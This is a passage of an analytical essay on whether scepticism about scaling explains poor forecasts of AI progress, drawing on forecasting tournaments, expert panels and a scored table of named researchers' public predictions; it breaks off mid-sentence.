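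f = (1 − w)g + we

Listening to specialists lowers the forecast only if *e* is below *g*, that is, if she thinks they expect slower progress than she would have expected without them.

In the tournament, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' MATH forecasts were already much lower than the experts' in the first forecasts, made before the two groups had met, so the experts in the tournament had not caused those low forecasts. The superforecasters also knew what those experts thought. On the long-term questions, according to Hadshar, they predicted the experts' answers about as well as the experts themselves did. Deferring to the experts would have raised the superforecasters' forecasts.

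The forecasters may instead have adopted the doubts of specialists outside the tournament. For the 2021 contest, the obvious possible source is the warning in the MATH paper. Suppose the specialists expected no progress in the first year (e = 6.9%) and the Hypermind forecasters would have been exactly right without them (g = 50.3%). To end up at 12.7%, the forecasters would have had to give the specialists' view a weight of 87%. If they had weighted the two views equally, their own view would have been 18.5%, which is still 32 points too low. Deferring to specialists could have made the miss worse, but it could be the main cause only if the forecasters deferred to an implausible degree.

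The published rationales are more direct evidence of the tournament participants' reasoning, and expert doubt about scaling does appear in them. Hadshar quotes a team that cites "many experts arguing that we will not get to AGI with current methods". Another team wrote that current research was "a dead end for AGI". A third thought it likely that more computing power and data could not overcome some bottlenecks, and conceded that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". In the record, this is about the closest any group comes to naming scepticism about scaling as a possible cause of its own underprediction.

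But the teams also cited experts on the other side. The team that mentioned the "many experts" also pointed to people with short timelines, including the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and suggested that "it may be wise to defer somewhat" to those who had studied the subject at length. Another team wrote that most experts expected AGI within one to three decades, and one observed that the scaling hypothesis had recently become more popular, which made early dates more credible. One team said its members disagreed about the date of advanced AI because some were projecting from very recent trends, while others took the long view and remembered about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Those who took the long view were relying on history, so they needed no opinion about what larger networks can learn.

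Nearly all of these passages also come from questions about AGI, advanced AI or catastrophes caused by AI, rather than questions about test scores. A published comment on the MATH question points the other way. Its writer described how badly the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had underestimated progress on MATH, and concluded, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

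The rationales are limited evidence because they summarise a team's discussion without showing whether a superforecaster or an expert raised a given point, or how much it changed anyone's forecast. A forecaster may also have absorbed a general impression that language models were overrated without writing it down. Still, if the reply were right, the generalists' forecasts would have been pulled down towards those of the specialists they listened to, but in the tournament the specialists' forecasts were higher.

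### Who the tournament's AI experts were

The tournament had few AI experts of any kind, so the experts' better results do not show that specialists in language technology would have forecast well. About 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk, but only nine gave a date for advanced AI and five estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. For another set of AI questions, *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* combines the AI experts with specialists in other subjects because there were too few AI experts to report separately.

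The experts were also an unusual group, because the institute had invited people to spend months debating threats to human survival. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A language researcher who thought that models trained on text would never understand anything had little reason to accept the invitation, and about half of the NLP researchers in the metasurvey held roughly that view in the same summer. If people like them mostly stayed away, the 21.4% that the experts gave to the MATH result is probably higher than a random sample of NLP researchers would have given, but nobody collected the forecasts needed to measure the difference.

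## Two forecasting surveys of 2025 and 2026

Two later surveys recorded more about their forecasters' beliefs than the 2022 tournament did. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected benchmark forecasts from 421 people who also said when they expected HLMI. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same few hundred experts new questions about once a month and has them explain their answers in writing.

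### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected fast progress

Most of AI Digest's respondents were early in their careers. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less, so about 15% of all respondents had more than five. Three quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. About nine in ten therefore expected it sooner than 2042, the aggregate date from the machine-learning authors whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024.

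They forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. The other scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software projects | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
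| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified, and low on Cybench and OSWorld. On Cybench, where they did worst, the forecasters predicted 27 points of a 47-point rise (57%), while the crowd in Steinhardt's contest predicted only 13% of the first year's rise on MATH. AI Digest's respondents were also well calibrated. When they gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the result, it did so 81% of the time, on average across the five benchmarks.

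The miss on Cybench seems to have had little to do with theories of what models can learn. A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, and Epoch AI found two main reasons for the low ones. Some respondents said the benchmark looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because skill at hacking would bring them more scrutiny. Even a firm believer in scaling could hold this view of companies' incentives.

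OSWorld is a better example of a theoretical belief lowering a forecast. People who forecast low scores tended to think that the tasks needed skill with images as well as text, which language models often lack. People who forecast high scores tended to see the obstacles as engineering problems that could be solved with time and effort. The actual score was 12.6 points above the median forecast. Epoch AI thinks the doubters overstated their case, since a system can do much of OSWorld without using a graphical interface. But too few people gave reasons to tell how far this belief moved the median.

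The respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which has little to do with the limits of neural networks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, and had started from an outdated figure. Tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. The forecast was too low even though Epoch AI describes the respondents as "probably more bullish on rapid near-term AI progress than almost anyone".

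### Early and late timelines compared

Epoch AI divided the respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group forecast higher benchmark scores but was no more accurate. Its average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the second group, where higher is better. The medians were +0.023 and +0.088. In a t-test, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap between the averages was 0.39.

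Although this result is not statistically significant, the study was large enough to suggest that any true gap is small. A gap of 0.073 with p = 0.39 implies a standard error of about 0.085, so the true gap could plausibly lie between about 0.09 in favour of the early group and 0.24 in favour of the late group. Both ends of that range are small compared with the spread of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2.

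The groups could make different forecasts and still be equally accurate because the median forecasts were not consistently too low. On FrontierMath, a forecast of 30% missed by 10.7 points and a forecast of 50% by 9.3. Higher forecasts were more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. If every result had been far above the median forecast, as MATH's was in 2022, the people with early dates would probably have scored better.

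The comparison also covers a narrow range of opinion. Of the half who expected HLMI after 2030, four fifths expected it by 2040, so Epoch AI was mostly comparing people who expected HLMI within about five years with people who expected it within about fifteen. Few of the language researchers who thought that no amount of text would give a model understanding would appear in either group. A belief that matters a great deal in the wider field can seem unimportant in a sample where nearly everybody shares most of it.

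News may explain part of the difference in forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that it said had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that before the announcement the median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was around 10% above. The announcement may also have persuaded some people to expect HLMI sooner. If so, people who answered after it would have had both earlier HLMI dates and higher benchmark forecasts, even if neither opinion had influenced the other. An analyst could check this by comparing only people who answered in the same week.

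### Why a timeline is not a theory of scaling

A forecaster's date for advanced AI is only loosely tied to the benchmark scores they expect. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, expects AGI much later. Because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal, the two could agree on next year's scores and still give dates decades apart.

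A person's timeline can be split into two parts. Let *b* be the number of years until systems master today's benchmarks, and *g* the number of further years from then until HLMI. The timeline is

T = b + g

If people's opinions about *b* and *g* are unrelated, the correlation between the timeline and the benchmark forecast is

r = σ_b / √(σ_b² + σ_g²)

where σ_b and σ_g measure how widely people differ about each part. Suppose that forecasters typically differ by one year about when the benchmarks will fall and by five years about what comes after. The correlation is then 1/√26, or about 0.2. People with early dates would forecast higher scores on average, as they did in AI Digest's survey, but knowing someone's date would tell you little about her forecast for a particular test.

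Scepticism about scaling could lengthen either part. A researcher who thinks language models can't reason may expect them to fail at hard mathematics, which makes *b* longer. Another may expect models to pass the tests by recombining patterns from their training, without gaining general ability, which makes *g* longer but leaves her benchmark forecasts high.

Epoch AI's grouping of respondents further weakens the contrast. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031 when he compared his views with Erdil's, so a cut-off at 2030 would have put him in the late group with Erdil.

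### A standing panel of experts

LEAP surveys a much broader group than AI Digest does. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, in which 339 experts completed at least one survey. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys and awards further prizes for accuracy. On many questions, panellists give three numbers, such as the scores they think a system has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below.

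The panel's forecasts differed little between professions. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Economists were not consistently doubtful, nor were company employees consistently optimistic.

Of the 408 comparisons, 32 looked significant. About 20 would have done so by chance if the groups did not differ at all, but that number can vary widely because many of the comparisons involve the same people answering about the same quantity in different years. Murphy and colleagues regard 32 as close to what chance would produce. They also warn that tests on groups of this size can miss real differences. With 76 people in each of two groups, a test would miss a difference of 0.3 standard deviations more than half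 the time.

A researcher's employer or university department is a poor guide to their theoretical beliefs. In the metasurvey of 2022, language researchers with similar jobs split almost evenly over whether a text-only model could understand anything. If the computer scientists and economists on the panel include similar proportions of believers and doubters, the two groups will give similar forecasts even if belief strongly affects each person's answer. Murphy and colleagues adjusted their results so that the respondents matched the people they had invited in age, experience, employer and other traits, and this changed the results little. But they could not adjust for opinions about scaling, because they did not know the opinions of the people who declined.

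The panel also shows how much of the variation a difference in beliefs could possibly explain. Murphy and colleagues combined each expert's range of likely outcomes into a single distribution and divided its variance into two parts:

Var = (1/n) Σ σᵢ² + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The variance in the experts' forecasts has two parts, the average uncertainty within each expert's own forecast and the disagreement between the experts' central estimates. Across all the questions where experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. A belief that some experts hold and others reject can explain at most the disagreement. Neither part measures how far the whole group was from what eventually happened.

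### What fast and slow forecasters gave as reasons

The panel's written explanations are more directly relevant to the question of theory. The experts and superforecasters wrote over 600,000 words of them in the first three rounds, and Murphy and colleagues summarise the arguments of people with high and low forecasts separately.

Panellists discussed the limits of current methods most plainly when asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. They estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by each of three dates. The median expert gave 60% for 2040, but a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more. Most of those with high forecasts thought that gradual improvements to language models would be enough, especially when combined with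 specialised tools and human mathematicians. Those with low forecasts often argued that language models could not do this kind of work at all. Several called for "entirely new architectures", and some named systems that combine neural networks with logical rules, an approach that many respondents to the AAAI survey also favoured.

One expert explained how this belief led to a late date. If the problems need insights absent from the training data, the expert argued, language models will not solve them, and researchers will have to invent other kinds of AI. The expert thought this would take time, but expected a longer delay from persuading researchers who were "riding the wave" of language models that the alternatives were worth their effort. The late date therefore rested on a view of how scientists behave as well as a view of what scaling lacks.

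But people with low forecasts gave many other reasons:

- Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes.
- The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, which led many to treat the earliest dates as nearly impossible.
- Some read "substantially assist" strictly, so that ordinary help from an AI system would not count.
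- One person thought there was at most a 60% chance that anybody could solve any of the remaining problems at all.

None of these people needed an opinion about neural networks to make a low forecast. Many with high forecasts relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, and they may have trusted him more than they trusted scaling.

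The panellists who expected slow progress in general were divided in a similar way. Some said that any real advance would need "a massive paradigm shift", which is scaling scepticism in the strict sense. Others cited shortages of energy and good training data, or the cost of computing power. Both views lead to a late date, but someone in the second group may still think that larger models would reason well if companies could build them.

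People who doubted the methods did not usually forecast stagnation. On FrontierMath, those with low forecasts argued that the fastest progress was over, or that giving a model more computing time for each answer would not overcome the limits of its design. Yet three quarters of the experts expected a best score of at least 60% by the end of 2030, about three times the best score at the time of the survey. The median forecast was 75%.

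It is unclear how much weight these explanations deserve as evidence of what caused the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues describe arguments as common or frequent but seldom say how many people made them, and they do not report how much lower those people's forecasts were. The institute also gives prizes for good explanations, which rewards persuasive writing. A panellist may have chosen a number by extending a trend and then written about architecture because it made a better argument.

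### Criticisms of the wording

The question about the general speed of progress, which prompted the remarks about a paradigm shift, also drew the most criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 in several paragraphs each. Panellists then estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The first version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as the chance that each scenario would come closest to reality.

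Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that starting from this scenario might raise panellists' expectations, and that one in which AI barely improved would have been a better lower end.

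One of the paper's authors replied that "best matching" allowed for outcomes slower than the slow scenario, that other questions covered a wider range of possibilities, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario's level. The institute was testing how wording affected the panel's answers. Even so, a panellist who expected language models to stall completely had to choose the same answer as one who expected robots to load dishwashers, so the 28% doesn't measure how many experts were strong sceptics.

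The writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), raised a different problem. A forecast of how many colleagues will choose an answer is not the same as a belief that the answer is true. Consider an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks that 85% of the panel would recognise it if it came, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if it did not. Her best estimate of the percentage is

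0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The 35% combines her view of AI with her view of the panel. It also depends on the scoring rule. According to titotal, the institute used a penalty that grows with the square of the error, which makes the average her best answer. If the penalty grew in proportion to the error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too.

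The team corrected the paper to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel. It defended the question, arguing that the institute can reward accuracy only if outcomes can be checked, and that a panel's collective judgement is likely to be better than one person's. Ezra Karger, a co-author, added that each of the paper's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. He was right that the error affects only a small part of the paper, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest.

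This problem matters more for anyone who wants to connect beliefs with forecasts, because one of the questions that came closest to asking the panel about the limits of AI has the same form. In the second round, experts predicted what share of the panel would agree, by the end of 2030, that each of several weaknesses was a serious cognitive limitation of the best systems. A sceptic who thought her colleagues were too easily impressed would give a low figure, and so would a believer who expected the weaknesses to disappear. titotal's remedy, which would help in both cases, is for the institute to ask panellists first for their own probabilities and then, separately, for their predictions about the panel.

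Good Judgment, which supplied the panel's superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on the fifth round made superforecasters sound more impressed by AI forecasting systems than the full report did. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter.

### Early results

The panel's clearest miss so far is its forecast for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Although the benchmark's problems change over time, the Forecasting Research Institute says the final result for 2026 will be at least 33%.

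A reader commented on the institute's post that the hard set had only 15 problems. When the panel made its forecasts, the best models had solved one each, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, about three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The reader added that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model by only two.

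Small sets of problems also make the best score misleading. Suppose ten models each had a 14% chance of solving any given problem. If their successes were independent, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one model solved four or more problems, a score of 27%. In reality, models tend to solve the same problems, so the effect would be smaller. But a panellist who correctly judged a typical model's ability, and forgot that the question counted only the best result, would have forecast too low even if they had no doubts about scaling.

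It is too early to score the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the panel that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected a record of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

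The record was therefore still just below the median forecast, with more than seven months left in which it could only rise. The forecast implies that the time horizon would grow about 3.2-fold a year. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues thought the actual rate was probably between fourfold and tenfold a year, which would take the horizon from 1.5 hours in April to between 4 and 7.5 hours by the end of December. The median expert was forecasting slower growth than the low end of the institute's range. The experts may have expected growth to level off, or they may have stayed close to the latest figure, as the Hypermind forecasters had done with MMLU. The median expert did not expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028.

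In the first three rounds, superforecasters predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of comparisons and more in only 4%. They had also been more cautious than the experts in the 2022 tournament. But in the spring of 2026, they expected both the eight-hour horizon and AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

Sarma and colleagues value the panel because it questions the same people repeatedly. The institute twice asked panelists, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-point scale how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Credit cards rank at 7 on this scale, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. Most people changed their answer by less than a point, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that. If these larger increases and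 decreases were equally likely, an imbalance of this size would occur more than one time in five. Many of the individual changes probably reflect little more than the difficulty of giving the same answer twice.

### The question about what would enable or block AGI

The survey of April and May 2026 came closest to asking about scaling directly. Panellists gave dates for AGI and answered a question about which factors would enable or block it by 2040. The institute's June post on the results mentions this question but doesn't include the answers.

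The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Treated as one person's forecast, these answers give a 50% chance of AGI by about 2057, which is later than 2050 because of the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 gave 2042 for HLMI, fifteen years earlier, although HLMI also requires machines to do physical work.

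An expert could give a late date because she thinks current methods have a ceiling, expects energy to run short, or doubts that a majority of the panel would ever agree on anything called AGI. An analyst might be able to use the answers about enabling and blocking factors to distinguish these reasons. If the institute recorded each panellist's own opinion, the analyst could compare the other forecasts of those who said AGI needed a new kind of architecture with everyone else's.

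The institute also says it plans to look for schools of thought among the panellists. It would use clustering algorithms to group panellists with similar answers, then read each group's explanations. It does not appear to have published such an analysis yet. The 2022 metasurvey suggests that the groups may not be clearly separated, since Michael and colleagues found that a few camps could not capture most of the disagreement among language researchers. Panellists with similar forecasts would also not necessarily share a theory.

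The answers about AGI would be more useful for finding the sceptics. The time-horizon forecasts from the same survey could then be used to test whether people who thought AGI needed a new architecture forecast lower figures than the rest. METR's record at the end of 2026 will show whether the others' forecasts were close.

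## Public predictions by named researchers

The contests and panels collected forecasts that organisers could score, but they seldom asked what the forecasters thought about scaling. Well-known researchers argue about scaling in public for years and occasionally make predictions, so we can compare a researcher's theory with their own forecasts. However, these statements are not a systematic sample, and many are too vague to check.

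### Which statements count

A fair comparison needs one rule for both sides. A statement counts if:

1. The speaker made it before anyone knew the outcome.
2. It concerns what AI systems can do, and it gives either a date or a task that somebody could test.
3. The speaker's view of scaling, or of neural networks in general, was on record by then.
4. The date has passed, or the event has happened, by October 2026.

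A prediction is too slow if machines achieved the capability sooner than it allowed, and too fast if the predicted date passed without it. A late date for AGI does not make someone a sceptic, since people also disagree about dates for reasons other than scepticism, as Lifland and Erdil do.

That restriction excludes some informative bets. In 2022 researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several events would happen before 2026. The prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists among the events a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU and a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware. By February 2025 traders gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. They had bet on long timelines, though, not on a limit to what scaling could do.

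### People who doubted scaling

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has the longest record. In *Deep Learning*, an appraisal from January 2018, he wrote that the method "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012. He used the image again in his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). A commenter on his newsletter pointed out that GPT-4, a significant advance over GPT-3, appeared about a year later. Marcus replied in an interview with Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't produce AGI. The wall has no date on either reading, so neither essay counts as a dated forecast.

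Marcus made a more testable claim in the same year. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had argued that newer models quickly fixed most of the errors Marcus had listed, including GPT-2 errors that Marcus described in 2020. Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* quotes the reply. Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away. He offered to bet that GPT-4 would still fail at physical, temporal and causal reasoning, and Alexander declined. Users found such failures soon after GPT-4 came out, so Marcus was about right. However, his prediction was easy to meet, because a model can improve enormously and still make some mistakes of each kind.

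Marcus's later wagers are more demanding. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI systems would not be able to do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Four of the ten are at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do, so Brundage needs AI to do at least two of those four to win.

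He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. In an ordinary bet, those odds would make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000). But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever the result, which decides only who picks the charity, so the odds can't be converted into a probability. Marcus also predicted during 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In the yearly review *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged him correct. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading-comprehension task, but not any four of the tasks.

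The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. About half of the NLP researchers in the 2022 metasurvey held a similar view. The debate had begun on Twitter in 2018, and the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* notes that the claim had caused interest, debate and "sometimes outright confusion".

Most of Bender and Koller's argument concerns what understanding is, which no test score could settle. But in an appendix to their paper, they asked GPT-2 five times to continue the words "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. This claim has no date, but a single success would refute it. In May 2020, weeks before the conference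 where they presented the paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had added two-digit numbers without error after seeing a few examples, so the prediction underestimated what such models could do.

That result doesn't refute the main thesis, because someone can accept it and still deny that GPT-3 knew what a number is. But Bender and Koller had used arithmetic to illustrate what the thesis implied about behaviour, and it led them to a wrong prediction.

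Yann LeCun helped develop the neural networks behind modern image recognition, but he doubts that text alone is enough to train them. In January 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he gave an example in Fridman's interview *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object resting on it moves too. LeCun thought that no text explained this, and that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. By 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering the question of what happens to the object, so he had underestimated what such a system could answer. He could reply that a right answer does not prove that the system has a model of the physical world, and that the example had been on the web since the interview.

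In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, he recalls advocating self-supervised learning, in which a network trains by predicting parts of its own data, and concedes that he "did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP". But his view of text is unchanged. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* quotes him as saying that human-level AI will never come from training on text alone. He says a small child takes in about as much raw information through sight as the largest models get from their training text, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. Yet he also expects language models to do well at coding and mathematics, so his views give him no reason to forecast low scores on MATH or SWE-bench.

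François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the only sceptical prediction that concerns a benchmark score and has a deadline. He built the ARC benchmark from small puzzles with coloured grids, in which a solver sees a few examples of a rule and must apply it to another grid. He designed each puzzle to be new because he thinks language models retrieve memorised procedures and cannot invent new ones.

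In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet about the coming year (*Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80%, but did not rule it out. He said one would have to look at how the model got there, since a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. In Patel's clip *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI* (2024), Chollet answered "quite possibly yes" when asked whether such a score within a year would mean AGI.

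Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's computing limits and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. Chollet called it a real advance in adapting to new tasks but said it was not AGI. His forecast was too slow, but it is harder to tell whether his theory was wrong. In June, he and Patel had discussed the best method at the time, which Patel said reached 35% by continuing to train a small model on each puzzle during the test. Chollet said such models got 1% or 2% without that step, and he regarded adapting at test time as the missing part of intelligence. Patel answered that many believers in scaling also expected to need it, and he thought adding it to a large model would be fairly simple. Because o3 spends a great deal of computing on each question before answering, both sides could cite it as support. The disagreement that mattered for the forecast was about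 how soon somebody would get test-time adaptation working in a large model.

### People who backed scaling or deep learning

Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" (August 2021) is the most detailed forecast by anyone in the group. He extrapolated the growth in model size and wrote a story for each year to 2026. Like most supporters, he expected scaling to work. But he wrote of 2025, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and expected developers to concentrate on systems that worked for longer before answering. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls the results "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo told her that he had reasoned from one obvious next step to another and had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

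In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded the predictions for 2022 to 2024. The yearly rows of the summary table show 19 of 35 predictions fully correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct and seven wrong, though the table's own totals are slightly off. The share fully correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and concluded that the overall pace was accurate and that the predictions about AI capabilities were, if anything, too cautious.

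Kokotajlo's predictions were about right overall, with errors in both directions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, American restrictions on chip exports and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than he expected. The wave of AI propaganda he expected did not come. He also admits that he overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, but he rejects Collier's suggestion that he expects too much of the physical world in general, since he had also predicted that there would be no self-driving cars.

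The heads of AI companies mostly forecast shorter timelines. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In Fortune (2025), Marcus traces that date to faith in scaling. Taylor rates the prediction "mostly false", but notes that AI's abilities are so uneven that the prediction is hard to evaluate. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure".

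Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor scores this as false for September 2025, and thinks lines of code would not be the relevant measure anyway. That autumn, Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies the company worked with. The timeline was too short for programming as a whole.

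Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken prediction is older and concerns images, so it is more relevant to confidence in deep learning than to the dispute over language. According to Nautilus, he said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Programs did match specialists on some narrow image-reading tasks in that time, but hospitals kept employing and training radiologists. In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

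Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", a forecast that can't be scored yet. Several people have graded the essay, but the clearest misses that two of them found concern other subjects. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard whose writer estimates that more than 30% of its text is AI-generated, marks as wrong his expectation that freely available models would fade. *How did Leo do* (2026) identifies his forecast that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, when it was at most about $60 billion that spring. The forecasters in AI Digest's survey had underestimated revenue in 2025.

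### The scoreable predictions

Nine statements meet all four conditions.

| | Too slow | About right | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Bender and Koller, arithmetic (2020); LeCun, the table (2022); Chollet, ARC (2024) | Marcus, GPT-4's failures (2022); Marcus, ten tasks (2025) | None |
| Supporters | None | Kokotajlo, scenario (2021) | Hinton, radiology (2016); Musk, smarter than any human (2024); Amodei, code (2025) |

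Eight other predictions were left out because they gave neither a date nor a task to test. Six came from sceptics. Four of these were by Marcus: his essays of 2018, 2020 and 2022, and his tweets of April 2022 saying that "Compositionality is the wall", which the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki reproduces on its *Gary Marcus* page. The other two were Bender and Koller's thesis about meaning and LeCun's claim about human-level AI. Two predictions came from supporters. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis claimed that larger networks would keep gaining abilities, and Sam Altman said that "AGI is going to be wild" on the day OpenAI released an image generator.

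Six of the sceptics' statements were therefore excluded and five kept, while two of the supporters' were excluded and four kept. One man made most of the sceptics' excluded statements, and a longer search through company heads' speeches would surely find more vague remarks from supporters. There is still reason to expect a real difference, because people who say a breakthrough is coming soon can be asked when, while people who say a method cannot do something have no date to give.

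The sceptics' claims are also lopsided in another way. A claim that a system will never do something can only turn out too slow or stay open, because it can never be confirmed. LeCun's remark and Bender and Koller's are both of this kind. They are in the table only because they were refuted, so neither could have appeared under "about right". A prediction with a deadline, such as Hinton's, can be judged wrong when the deadline passes.

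### Why the table cannot give a rate

Of the six wrong predictions, the three by sceptics underestimated progress and the three by supporters overestimated it. If belief made no difference and three of the six were underestimates, the chance that all three would be the sceptics' is 1 in 20. But this probability isn't meaningful, because the six are not a random sample. People remember them partly because they were wrong.

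Suppose that 30% of a group's predictions are wrong, and that people are five times as likely to remember and repeat a wrong one as a right one. The share of wrong predictions among those that people remember is then

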